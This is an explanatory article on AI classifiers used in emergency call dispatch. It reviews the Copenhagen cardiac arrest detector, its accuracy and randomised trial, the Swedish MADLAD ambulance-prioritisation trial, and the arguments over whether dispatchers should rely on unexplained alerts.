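# Explaining opaque classifier predictions to human operators under time pressure

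## When an unexplained alert contradicts the operator

Some ambulance services now run classifiers, which are models that assign inputs to categories, on live emergency calls. When the software detects signs of a cardiac arrest, it alerts the operator handling the call. If the alert contradicts what the operator has already concluded and comes without a reason, the operator has seconds to choose between the two. Researchers disagree about what the operator should do then, and about whether the software should supply a reason at all.

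Much of the evidence comes from Copenhagen, where the ambulance service began using a cardiac arrest detector regularly in autumn 2020. Its operators are dispatchers, the nurses and paramedics who answer calls to the emergency number 112. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (2026), a review, also lists cardiac arrest models from Sweden and South Africa. Seattle's fire department has used live prompts from Corti, which made the Copenhagen detector, since December 2023, but for routing callers to a nurse line, The Next Web reported in June 2026. Across the United States, 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating some kind of AI, according to a poll of 740 emergency communications professionals that Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December. The respondents wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcription and translation,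 whereas handling cardiac arrest is among the least routine parts of a dispatcher's job.

### One call

Den Præhospitale Virksomhed, the region's ambulance service, included an illustrative call in its slides presenting the project, *Kunstig intelligens, stemmegenkelse og perspektiver i sundhedsvæsenet* (2017). At 22 seconds the dispatcher asks whether the man is breathing. At 34 seconds his relative answers that he is breathing now, "or...", and trails off. At 1:13 the relative adds that his breathing has changed, that he is gasping and that it sounds like snoring. Two seconds later an alarm appears. In this early mock-up, the alarm included a probability of "over 90%" and a suggestion to start chest compressions, both of which are absent from the version dispatchers later received.

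If the dispatcher had received that bare alert during the call and accepted the answer at 34 seconds, the dispatcher would have doubted the alert, because a man who breathes normally is not in cardiac arrest. But a patient whose heart has stopped may keep gasping for a while, because the lower brainstem can still drive the muscles. A layperson can easily mistake this gasping, called agonal breathing, for normal breathing, so a caller who says "he is breathing" may be honest but misleading. *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest in emergency calls* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019), which tested the Copenhagen software on recorded calls, reports that agonal breathing occurs in 55% of witnessed arrests.

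A patient in cardiac arrest is unresponsive, so the caller is always a bystander, such as a spouse or a passer-by, and the dispatcher learns everything through that person. In the arrests that Blomberg and colleagues studied, about one caller in five was not at the patient's side. The dispatcher has to recognise the arrest and then talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions that keep some blood moving until the ambulance arrives.

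Each minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by roughly 10%, and after 15 minutes it is close to zero. These figures come from *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), an assessment of the Copenhagen system by some forty researchers, two of them from the ambulance service. The 10% is a rule of thumb. If the chance of survival fell each minute by a tenth of what remained, about a fifth of the starting chance would be left after 15 minutes, so the true decline must be steeper.

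On the 2014 recordings, the software took a median of 44 seconds to recognise an arrest, and the dispatchers took 54. A ten-second delay reduces the patient's chance of survival by one or two percent. The reduction is far greater when nobody recognises the arrest before the ambulance crew arrives, and Copenhagen's dispatchers missed about a quarter of arrests. They get little practice, since around 1% of calls concern a cardiac arrest and each of the roughly 65 dispatchers handles 10 to 20 a year. *ChatCPR*, a May 2026 essay in Sensible Medicine, gives American figures that are no better, with about 75 seconds to recognition and nearly three minutes before compressions start.

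### From call audio to alert

The Copenhagen software processes the audio of both caller and dispatcher on every 112 call. It cuts the sound into brief slices, measures the energy at each frequency with a Fourier transform, and uses a neural network to turn these measurements into text. The ambulance service had Corti build this speech recogniser because off-the-shelf products failed on poor phone lines and distressed, shouting callers, and because no Danish language model was readily available in 2018.

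The resulting text is rough. *MultiQT* (Havtorn, Latko and colleagues, 2020) describes a related Corti system for English emergency calls. That system's recogniser made about one error for every three words, even after training on 600 hours of such calls. The equivalent figure for the Danish recogniser is not public.

A second model, the classifier, takes the text and estimates the probability that the call concerns a cardiac arrest. Corti trained it on calls from 2014, each labelled by whether it had turned out to be an arrest. It responds to patterns of question and answer more than to single keywords. In an example the project's leader gave Zicari and colleagues, the probability rises when the caller says yes to a question about unconsciousness and rises again when the caller then mentions blue lips, and the two together set off the alert.

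The software recalculates its estimate every second from the whole conversation so far, according to *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), which reports a later trial. Once the estimate passes a preset threshold, a conspicuous notice appears on the dispatcher's main screen. A photograph in *Kunstig intelligens kommer patienterne til gavn* (2021), a catalogue of AI projects by the regional government, Region Hovedstaden, shows the notice with the caption "Alarm for muligt hjertestop" (alarm for possible cardiac arrest).

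Accounts differ on what dispatchers were supposed to do after an alert. According to the trial report, a dispatcher could ignore the alert, but one who heeded it had to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed car at once, which makes the alert close to an order once accepted. Zicari and colleagues instead describe a protocol in which the alert prompts the dispatcher to ask again whether the patient is conscious and breathing.

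An earlier version of the software also used background sound, which can include agonal breathing, a strong sign of cardiac arrest. But passing buses and chairs scraping across a floor make similar noises, which caused many false alerts. The designers therefore restricted the model to words, knowing that this discarded some good evidence. In the call above, the model can use the relative's description of the man's gasps but not the sound of the gasps themselves.

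The display also shows only suspected arrests, so a blank screen is weak evidence that there is no arrest. The software may have found nothing, failed to recognize the speech of a caller who was not speaking Danish, or not processed the call at all. During the trial period, overloaded servers left about a quarter of calls unprocessed. The alert also depends partly on the dispatcher, whose questions are part of the text the model analyzes. Zicari and colleagues point out that a dispatcher who suspects an arrest may steer the conversation in a way that leads the model to flag one.

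Finally, dispatchers cannot see which words triggered an alert. For them the detector is an opaque model, meaning one whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. This is partly because Corti keeps the details secret. But even if Corti disclosed everything, nobody could trace a deep neural network's arithmetic by eye, especially during a call.

### How often the alert is right

Blomberg and colleagues compared the software with the dispatchers on the 169,049 calls it processed between September 2018 and the end of 2019, of which 1,110 were cardiac arrests.

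| Measure | What it counts | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of arrests flagged | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | Share of other calls not flagged | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged calls that were arrests | 17.8% | 55.8% |

When an alert appears, the dispatcher wants to know how likely it is to be true. This is the positive predictive value, and it is below one in five. It differs from sensitivity, the 85% chance that an alert will appear if the gasping man is in cardiac arrest, and from specificity, the 97.4% chance that no alert will appear if he has only fainted.

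Most alerts from a detector with 97.4% specificity can be false because arrests are rare. The published rates imply about 940 true alerts and about 4,370 false ones, which is 2.6% of the nearly 168,000 other calls. The likelihood ratio gives the same result. It is how many times more probable an alert is when there is an arrest than when there isn't, here 85.0 divided by 2.6, or about 33. Before anyone speaks, the odds of an arrest are 1 to 151. An alert raises them to 33 to 151, a probability of about 18%.

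A dispatcher 75 seconds into a call no longer starts from odds of 1 to 151, because the remark about snoring has already shifted them. The software used the same remark, so multiplying those shifted odds by 33 would count it twice.

All these figures depend on the threshold, the estimated probability at which the alert appears. A lower threshold might have triggered the alert in the example at 34 seconds, because of the hesitant "or...", but it would also have triggered alerts in many more calls about people who had only fainted. The designers favoured sensitivity because they judged a missed arrest much worse than a false alarm, but they also wanted to avoid so many false alarms that dispatchers stopped trusting the alerts. Zicari and colleagues found no justification for the exact balance the designers chose.

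### Confidence, track record and explanation

People who say that an alert should come with "more information" may mean the model's confidence, its track record or an explanation. Confidence is the model's own estimate for this call, like the "over 90%" in the 2017 mock-up. A track record is a count of how earlier alerts turned out, such as the 17.8% above. An explanation is information on why the model gave this output for this input. In the example, it might be that "gasping" and "snoring" pushed the estimate over the threshold. Copenhagen's dispatchers get only the alert during a call, according to *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), a study of whether this system needs explanations.

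A detector's stated confidence can conflict with its track record. If every alert carried an accurate "over 90%", more than nine in ten would be true. Dispatchers will learn to disregard that figure if a detector shows it on every alert but is right on fewer than one in five. Amann and colleagues warn that deep networks can be very confident and wrong, so a confidence figure is useful only after someone has compared it with outcomes.

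Track records average over calls, so they can hide differences between them. The Copenhagen software missed more cardiac arrests when the caller was in another room or driving to the patient, and when the caller spoke no Danish or had a heavy dialect. The 85% figure is therefore probably too high for a tourist calling in German.

An explanation gives the dispatcher something to check against the call, but it does not show that the alert is right. The word "snoring" may have driven the estimate even if the man is only snoring. Amann and colleagues distinguish global explainability, which concerns the model as a whole, from local explainability, which concerns a single prediction. A staff briefing on how the detector works provides some global explanation, but a dispatcher with a doubtful alert on the screen lacks a local one.

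### Two ways to go wrong, and three answers

If the man is in cardiac arrest and the dispatcher dismisses the alert because the relative mentioned breathing, the error is under-reliance, which means overriding or ignoring a machine when it is right. Over-reliance is following a machine when it is wrong, as when the man is in a heavy sleep and the dispatcher has the relative start compressions because of the alert. This second error usually does less harm, since a living patient will probably fight back before long, but prolonged compressions can break ribs, and the ambulance is unavailable to somebody else.

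Both terms depend on how the case turned out, which the dispatcher learns too late. Automation bias concerns how the decision was made. It is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. A dispatcher who stops asking about breathing once the alert appears shows automation bias even if the man is in cardiac arrest. A dispatcher who drops a well-founded suspicion because no alert has appeared shows it too.

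In Copenhagen, the more visible problem was that dispatchers did not act on alerts, and the trial found no significant gain in recognition when dispatchers could see them. Amann and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of explanations. They argue that a dispatcher who disagrees with an opaque model has no basis for an informed choice about whether to follow it. This slightly overstates the problem, because by their own account the protocol told dispatchers to question the caller again, and the caller's answers could inform that choice.

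Three answers to the dispatcher's problem are on offer:

- Follow the alert, because tests on many thousands of calls have shown that the software catches arrests which dispatchers miss.
- Have the software explain the alert, so that the dispatcher can judge whether its grounds hold for this caller and this patient.
- Use the alert as a prompt to check, by asking again about consciousness and breathing and acting on what the caller says.

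## Two randomised trials in ambulance dispatch centres

All three answers depend on an alert being able to change what a dispatcher does, which two randomised trials have tested on real calls. In Copenhagen, dispatchers recognised slightly more arrests when the alert was visible, but the gain was too small to rule out chance, and they were no faster. In Sweden, dispatchers followed unexplained advice from a different model four times out of five, and probably made slightly better choices as a result. The Copenhagen trial's numbers cast doubt on the usual explanation for its result, that dispatchers did not trust the software.

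### The test on recordings

The 2019 study by Blomberg and colleagues covered 108,607 recorded calls, including 918 for cardiac arrest. The software flagged 84.1% of the arrests, whereas the dispatchers had recognised 72.5% at the time. It also flagged 2.7% of the other calls, compared with 1.2% for the dispatchers.

The software caught 117 arrests that the dispatchers missed and missed 10 that they caught. Some of the 117 calls were unusually hard, because the caller could not reach the patient in 8.5% of them, compared with 1.8% of the calls where the dispatcher recognised the arrest. But the dispatcher had not asked about consciousness in 13% of the 117 calls, compared with 4% of the recognised arrests, so a timely reminder might have helped.

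The software made each of these predictions at the end of the recording, which is too late for a live call. Recordings also can't show how a dispatcher responds to an alert. The team therefore called for a randomised trial and was already running one when the paper came out.

### The Copenhagen trial

The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019 and used the same model. Whenever the software flagged a call, a random number generator determined whether the alert appeared on the dispatcher's screen. Blomberg and colleagues therefore compared calls rather than dispatchers, and any dispatcher could get both kinds of call. According to Zicari and colleagues, the project's leader had prepared the staff at four meetings, each with an hour of training. A pilot month followed in which every alert appeared.

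The team randomised 5,242 flagged calls and afterwards excluded 4,588 of them, 4,283 because the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry had no arrest on record. The rest included repeat calls, calls from the police and calls where someone had started CPR before phoning. That left 654 true arrests, 318 with a visible alert and 336 with a hidden one.

Removing calls after randomisation can bias a trial. Here nearly the same share of calls remained in each arm (12.3% and 12.6%), and the evaluators who listened to the recordings did not know which calls had shown an alert. More importantly, the removals limit the main result to true alerts, which were fewer than one in five.

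| Outcome | Alert visible (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Mean time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Interval from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Mean time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

For the difference in recognition, the trial report gives P = .15. If the alerts had no effect at all, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in seven. (A standard two-sided test on the published counts gives a P value of about .23, which leads to the same verdict.)

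The interval from the software's alert to the dispatchers' own recognition averaged about 20 seconds, whether or not they could see the alert. Dispatchers who could see it seem to have reached their conclusion through the conversation, at the same pace as they would have without it.

The trial did not measure survival. The project's leader told Zicari and colleagues that doing so would have required several centres, or about eight years in Copenhagen alone.

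The protocol, *Randomized clinical trial of machine learning assisted recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2019), is dated August 2019, almost a year after the first calls entered the trial. The trial report gives the same month for registration, but a copy of the registry entry at Syfrah (2020), a website that republishes trial records, gives 27 December, four days before the last calls. Late registration is a concern mainly because it lets researchers pick whichever outcome turned out well. This team reported no significant effect on its main outcome, so the concern is smaller than usual.

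### How much the alerts could have gained

Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers apparently did not comply with the alerts, where compliance means acting as the alert indicates. They noted that dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests if they had heeded every alert. But the alert was hidden from the dispatcher in 32 of those 54 calls. Non-compliance can therefore account for at most the other 22, which is 7% of the arrests with a visible alert.

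Even those 22 may not all have been mistakes. Zicari and colleagues report that some patients collapsed during the call, and that the software sometimes flagged a patient who had no symptoms yet but was in cardiac arrest when the ambulance arrived. A dispatcher who dismissed such an alert could have been right at the time.

The alerts also had little room to improve recognition. The trial counted only arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without help. Perfect compliance would therefore have added 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point difference the trial was sized to detect.

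The 10 points came from the 2014 recordings, where they were roughly the gap between software and dispatchers across all arrests. That was the wrong comparison for a trial restricted to flagged arrests. In 2014 dispatchers missed 117 of the 772 arrests that the software flagged (15%), so a 10-point gain would have been possible if they had heeded two out of three alerts in the calls they would otherwise have missed. By the time of the trial, they missed only 9.5% without help, so a gain of 10 points was no longer possible.

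A trial of this size could easily fail to detect a useful effect. If visible alerts had helped dispatchers recognise half of the arrests they would otherwise have missed, the chance of a statistically significant result would have been about two in three. If they had helped with a third, it would have been about one in three. The observed difference of 2.6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1.6 to 6.8, computed from the published counts. The data are therefore compatible with alerts that do nothing and with alerts that prevent most of the misses. The trial's size is a weaker explanation for the timing result, because dispatchers could have recognised the arrest faster in hundreds of calls and did not.

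Dispatchers may have improved between 2014 and the trial partly because of the project itself. According to the registry entry, the study's first aim was to find out whether any gain came from the alerts or from dispatchers' increased focus on cardiac arrest. Randomising call by call isolates the effect of the alert, since a more attentive dispatcher is more attentive in both arms. For the same reason, the trial can't measure the effect of the added attention. Blomberg and colleagues also suggest that dispatchers learned from the alerts they saw and then did better on calls where the alert was hidden. In either case, introducing the software could have helped patients without producing a difference between the arms.

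### Rival explanations

Lack of trust may still have played a part. Zicari and colleagues list it among several hypotheses that "need to be verified", but neither they nor the trial team measured it. They reproduced the findings from an anonymised version of the trial data, which confirms the counts but doesn't help explain them.

The assessors thought trust could depend on how managers presented the software. Dispatchers might welcome it if it was presented as a chance to learn, but resent it if it was presented as a way to expose their failures. They may also have paid too little attention to the alert. It was conspicuous, but it competed with a distressed caller, and the assessors wondered whether a sound would have conveyed more urgency. Dispatchers had helped design the alert, and the assessors suspected they might have preferred a display that put little pressure on them.

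False alarms are another possible explanation, since people tend to stop responding to a signal that is usually wrong. If the roughly 65 dispatchers shared the work evenly, each saw about 40 alerts in sixteen months, of which about five counted in the trial as true arrests. That is two or three alerts a month, far fewer than a nurse hears from a bedside monitor in one shift. It is also too few to learn much from, especially as ambulance crews had no regular way of telling dispatchers how a case had turned out, including when they had wrongly dismissed an alert.

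The simplest explanation is that the software and the dispatcher were using the same evidence. Once the caller has said enough to push the software's estimate over the threshold, a trained nurse has heard it too, and usually draws the same conclusion within half a minute. Zicari and colleagues were told that the software and the dispatchers missed the same patients, although the software missed fewer. *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), a later error analysis, also supports this explanation. According to the summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, the arrests that the software missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing or a language barrier, all of which can mislead a dispatcher too.

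The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A louder alert would help dispatchers who overlooked it, and a published track record or an explanation of the alert might help those who doubted it. If dispatchers already knew what the alert would show, none of these would help much. The trial compared one kind of alert with no alert, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities, and it provides no direct evidence on whether an explained alert would have done better. Blomberg and colleagues thought in hindsight that they should have taught dispatchers more about the model.

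### Choosing between waiting patients

The second trial, MADLAD, ran from February 2021 to December 2024 in the Swedish regions of Uppsala and Västmanland. Patients there with less urgent problems sometimes have to wait because no ambulance is free. When one becomes available, the dispatcher decides who gets it. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested whether a model could improve that decision.

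The model did not process the audio of the call. It used what the nurse who answered had entered into the computer, namely answers to structured questions and free-text notes, along with the type, place and time of the call and the patient's age and sex. This came to 2,367 variables, of which 1,432 stood for single words or pairs of words in the notes. From them the model estimated the probability of four events:

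- the crew finds something abnormal in the patient's airway, breathing, circulation or consciousness;
- the ambulance drives to hospital with lights and sirens;
- the crew gives treatment on the way or alerts the hospital;
- the patient enters hospital within 72 hours or dies within 30 days.

A weighted sum of the four, in the ratio 4:2:1:1, gave each patient a risk score.

To use the tool, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients and pressed a button. The server then randomly assigned the situation to the intervention or control arm. In the intervention arm, a mark appeared beside the patient with the highest score, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was low. The screen gave no reason for the recommendation, but the dispatcher could click the mark for further information about the assessment. In the control arm, the screen showed no advice. In both arms, the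 dispatcher conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls before sending the ambulance.

Spangler and colleagues judged each choice by the National Early Warning Score, which hospitals and ambulance services compute from vital signs such as pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. They used the first measurements available after the crew reached the patient. A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score, as did ties.

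Across 1,245 situations, dispatchers chose correctly 62.5% of the time without advice and 68.3% with it. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time, so dispatchers beat chance by about 7 percentage points on their own, and the advice added nearly 6 more.

When dispatchers could see the mark, they sent the ambulance to the model's choice in 80.9% of situations. In the control arm, where dispatchers could not see the score, their choice matched the model's in 54.0%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The mark therefore changed the decision in at least a quarter of situations. Compliance showed no clear trend over nearly four years.

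If dispatchers had always followed the model, they would have been right in an estimated 72.2% of situations, 3.9 points more than they achieved. The whole difference comes from the 19% of situations in which they overrode the model, where its choice would have been correct about 20 points more often than theirs. Spangler and colleagues added this analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

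The colour of the mark made almost no difference to how often dispatchers followed the model's advice. They followed high-confidence advice, marked red, 81.7% of the time and low-confidence advice, marked orange, 80.3% of the time, although the first was correct in 78.5% of situations and the second in 67.4%. The colour was a usable signal of when to rely on the model. If dispatchers had taken the model's choice when the mark was red and kept their own when it was orange, an estimated 71.8% of their choices would have been correct, almost as many as if they had followed the model every time. It is unknown whether they overlooked the colour, misunderstood it or chose to disregard it.

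### How firm the Swedish result is

The improvement of 5.8 points is barely statistically significant (P = .047). Some patients' vital signs were incomplete, and the researchers filled the gaps with plausible values drawn partly at random. They report that changing the random number generator's starting number can make the result non-significant. They had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped early because one researcher had to include the study in a doctoral thesis.

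The two arms also differ in size more than they should, with 969 situations in the advice arm and 876 in the control arm before any exclusions. Spangler and colleagues suspect that dispatchers who got no advice sometimes tried again, for instance by adding another patient to the comparison. They had anticipated this and set the server to give repeated requests for the same patients the same assignment, but that could not cover every variation of a request. They excluded 350 randomisations because no ambulance went out before the next attempt, and 200 of these were in the control arm.

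This makes the trial a weaker measurement. It is also weak evidence of trust, because people who distrust a tool do not usually press the button again to see its output.

Some of the supporting results agree with the main one. When the researchers judged the choices by what later happened to the patients, using the same outcomes that the model predicts, the figures were 69.6% with advice and 63.0% without. Dispatchers with advice also decided faster, taking a median of 96 seconds from pressing the button to sending the ambulance, compared with 202 without, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. On a fair reading, the advice certainly changed what dispatchers did and probably improved it a little.

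### Two different tasks

Spangler and colleagues cite the Copenhagen trial, where dispatchers did not comply, and conclude that researchers need to learn how to build trust in such tools. But their own dispatchers complied four times out of five with a model that was just as opaque to them, so opacity alone does not stop operators from acting on a model's output. Differences between the two tasks explain much of the difference in compliance.

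| | Copenhagen | MADLAD |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Alert during a live call | Mark beside one of the waiting patients |
| How it appears | Unprompted | At the dispatcher's request |
| Model's input | Words of the call, from speech recognition | Nurses' notes and structured data |
| How often the output is right | 17.8% of alerts | 72.2% of recommendations |
| Operators without it | Recognised 90.5% of flagged arrests | Chose correctly in 62.5% of situations |
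| Cost of following it when wrong | A needless emergency response, perhaps needless compressions | A sicker patient waits longer |

Most Copenhagen alerts were false, so a dispatcher who doubted one was probably right, even before considering what the caller had said. By contrast, a recommendation to choose one of two patients starts from nearly even odds, so it needs only a modest advantage to be worth following.

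The consequences of agreeing with the prediction also differ between the trials. Accepting a cardiac arrest alert commits an ambulance and a physician's car that might otherwise have stayed free. In the Swedish trial, an ambulance was going to one of the patients anyway, and the nurses had already judged all of them to be at fairly low risk.

The Swedish dispatchers also had less of their own judgement to give up. The person choosing had usually not spoken to the patients and learned about them from the nurses, whereas a Copenhagen dispatcher was still questioning the caller. Someone who has just heard a relative insist that the patient is breathing experiences disagreement with the model differently. MADLAD is therefore good evidence that dispatchers will use unexplained advice when they want help with a close decision, but much weaker evidence about how operators respond when an alert contradicts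 their own conclusion.

### Other evidence from dispatch centres

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* found only these two randomised trials in a search that ended on 8 August 2026. The review covers 18 studies published since 2021 and rates the Copenhagen trial as raising some concerns about bias and MADLAD as having a high risk of bias. Eleven of the other studies developed a model and tested it only on data from the same source, and none of the eleven checked whether the model's predicted probabilities matched observed frequencies. The review excluded conference papers and preprints, so it may have missed recent technical work.

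A Swedish evaluation in the review resembles the 2019 Copenhagen study. On recorded calls, a model detected 86% of cardiac arrests and took a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for the dispatchers. As in Copenhagen, the model's faster detection on recordings does not show that dispatchers would act sooner if they saw its alert.

Evaluations of AI in sustained use are also rare in the wider field. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings* (Miles, Brady and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 236 publications from 2013 to 2024 on AI in ambulance services and other emergency care outside hospitals. Fewer than 15% described a system in working use, and fewer than 5% described both sustained use and an evaluation.

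Results for newer models have so far come from recorded calls. Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, combined call transcripts with patients' hospital and prescription records in Bergen, Norway. Their model detected 81.0% of strokes with a specificity of 79.6%. It caught 9 of 14 strokes that the operators had missed, and correctly ruled out stroke in 9 of 41 patients whom the operators had wrongly suspected of having one. The hospital records could matter more than the accuracy figures suggest, since they give the model information that the operator does not have, an advantage the Copenhagen software lacked.

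ChatCPR, an AI agent that coaches bystanders through resuscitation, outperformed human dispatchers in every comparison on real 911 recordings, according to UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation*. ChatCPR's developers say trials in real emergencies are still to come.

Seattle's dispatchers receive prompts to steer callers to a nurse line, but the city has not tested the prompts in a trial. The fire department does not penalise dispatchers who ignore them. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that transfers rose by 32% after the prompts began. Corti had earlier announced a 50% rise. The increase suggests that dispatchers act on the prompts, although a before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen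 trial, had hoped that dispatchers would also become more consistent with one another, but they did not. He nevertheless said in 2025 that the system had proved itself and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls. The department told Beekman that it had no figures to share on whether callers fare better or worse.

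## The case for following a validated alert without an explanation

Dispatchers in Copenhagen were free to ignore an alert, and those in Seattle may ignore a prompt. Several philosophers and physicians have given reasons to do so rarely. They hold that a model's performance in tests is enough to justify relying on it, even if no one can say how it reached a particular output. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View. Under this view, a clinician may use an opaque model's output once the model has met the standards of safety and reliability that medicine sets for drugs and devices. The rival Explanation View requires that the clinician also receive an explanation of the output.

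### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Physicians prescribed aspirin long before anyone understood how it works. A trial showed that citrus fruit protected sailors from scurvy before anyone could explain why. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) gives this example and another in which a good explanation misled physicians. Dopamine makes patients pass more urine, so physicians used to give it to protect the kidneys. Trials later linked it to more kidney injury and more deaths.

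Pierce and colleagues conclude that accuracy is usually enough to justify a decision about the current patient. Understanding the causes matters more for future patients, because it helps researchers build better tools. Some authors even call a preference for more interpretable but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to that charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*.

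Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, support this position with a theory they call computational reliabilism, under which a physician has good reason to believe an output if a reliable process produced it. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the model: tests against known results, checks that a finding is not an artefact of the model, a history of successful and failed uses, and expert judgement. They doubt that explanations can replace this evidence, because the tool that generates an explanation is usually another algorithm that the physician also has to take on trust.

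The theory doesn't fit the Copenhagen detector neatly. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defines a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time. The detector was right on 97% of all calls, but a program that never raised an alert would have been right on 99.3%, and more than four in five of the detector's alerts were false. Given this record, an alert justifies believing that the probability of cardiac arrest has risen to about 18%, but not that a cardiac arrest is happening.

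Deferring to the more reliable party doesn't settle the matter either. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, objects that which party is more reliable can depend on the population and the level of detail. In Copenhagen it also depends on the type of error. The software caught more cardiac arrests, but the dispatchers raised far fewer false suspicions and were right on 99.5% of calls overall. Dispatchers deciding whether to follow an alert need to know how likely an arrest is when they and the software disagree, and how much harm each mistake would do.

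### The probability after a disagreement

Suppose the dispatcher has concluded that the gasping man is breathing normally, and then the alert appears. The simplest calculation treats the two judgements as independent. This means that the dispatcher is no more likely to miss an arrest when the software misses it, and no more likely to suspect one wrongly when the software gives a false alert.

After an alert alone, the odds of an arrest are 33 to 151. Dispatchers missed 22.5% of arrests and correctly suspected none in 99.6% of other calls, so a dispatcher's "no" has a likelihood ratio of 0.225/0.996, or about 0.23. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives roughly 1 to 20, a probability of just under 5%.

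A dispatcher who says "no" despite the alert is therefore still right about 95% of the time. But without the alert, the probability of an arrest after a "no" would be only about 1 in 670, so the alert raises it about thirtyfold.

The trial's own counts give a lower figure. Treating every alert as true would have added 54 recognised arrests, but Blomberg and colleagues calculated that it would also have meant a full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 more calls that did not need one. If these 1,573 calls in total are taken as the disagreements, 3.4% were arrests.

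However, the 54 come only from the 654 arrests left after the trial's exclusions, while the 1,519 come from all 4,283 false alerts. If dispatchers had missed arrests at the same rate in the roughly 305 excluded calls, the figure would again be close to 5%. They probably missed fewer, because a bystander was already giving CPR in some of those calls.

A second problem has the opposite effect. The other 2,764 false alerts concerned calls that received a full response anyway, but a full response does not mean that the dispatcher suspected an arrest. Based on their positive predictive value, dispatchers wrongly suspected an arrest in only about 680 of all the calls processed, so most of the 2,764 patients must have seemed gravely ill for some other reason. Even if all 680 false suspicions coincided with false alerts, the dispatcher did not suspect an arrest in about 3,600 other false alerts.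 The 54 missed arrests make up only 1.5% of the combined total.

### Two judges with the same evidence

This last figure is so far below 5% mainly because the software and the dispatchers tended to miss the same arrests. If their errors had been independent, dispatchers would have missed 22.5% of the arrests that the software flagged, but they missed 8.3%.

The 2014 recordings show the same pattern. The software flagged 98% of the cardiac arrests that dispatchers had recognised but only 46% of those they had missed. Its published sensitivity of 84% is a weighted average of the two. For a dispatcher who is about to miss an arrest, the relevant figure is 46%. In the extreme case, if a model missed every arrest the dispatcher missed, every alert it raised against the dispatcher's judgement would be wrong, however well it did on average.

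A second opinion is worth more if it draws on evidence the first did not have. Iversen and colleagues give a small example in their study of a Norwegian stroke model. The model detected 6 of the 14 strokes that operators had missed from call transcripts alone, and 9 when it also had the patients' hospital and prescription records. With or without the records, it cleared 9 of the 41 patients whom operators had wrongly suspected of having a stroke.

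Both results are worse than the model's overall figures, as one would expect if the same calls were difficult for both the model and the operators. The samples are too small to measure the effect. For 9 out of 14, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 87%, which includes the overall sensitivity of about 81%. The 41 patients were also hard cases by selection, since something in each call had made an operator think of stroke. A single researcher picked out both groups by hand, and Iversen and colleagues warn against drawing numerical conclusions from either. They also excluded children and calls about pregnancy or psychiatric problems, so the results don't cover all callers.

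### When a doubtful alert deserves action

An alert that is probably false may still be worth following, because the two possible mistakes differ so much in cost. Let *p* be the probability of an arrest, *M* the harm from a miss that acting would have prevented, and *F* the cost of a response that nobody needed. Ignoring the alert costs *pM* on average, and following it costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Following is better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as saying that

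*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The dispatcher should act on any probability above 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false response, or above 10% if a miss is only 9 times as bad. The table applies this rule to the three estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | Probability of an arrest | How many times worse a miss must be to justify acting |
|---|---|---|
| Software and dispatcher judge independently | just under 5% | about 20 |
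| 54 missed arrests against 1,519 false alerts without a full response | 3.4% | 28 |
| 54 missed arrests against some 3,600 false alerts where the dispatcher suspected no arrest | 1.5% | 67 |

For ambulances and physician-staffed cars, 28 is the most useful figure because it includes only the calls where following the alert would have changed what the service sent. For needless chest compressions, 67 is a closer estimate because the dispatcher might start those even when a full response was already on its way.

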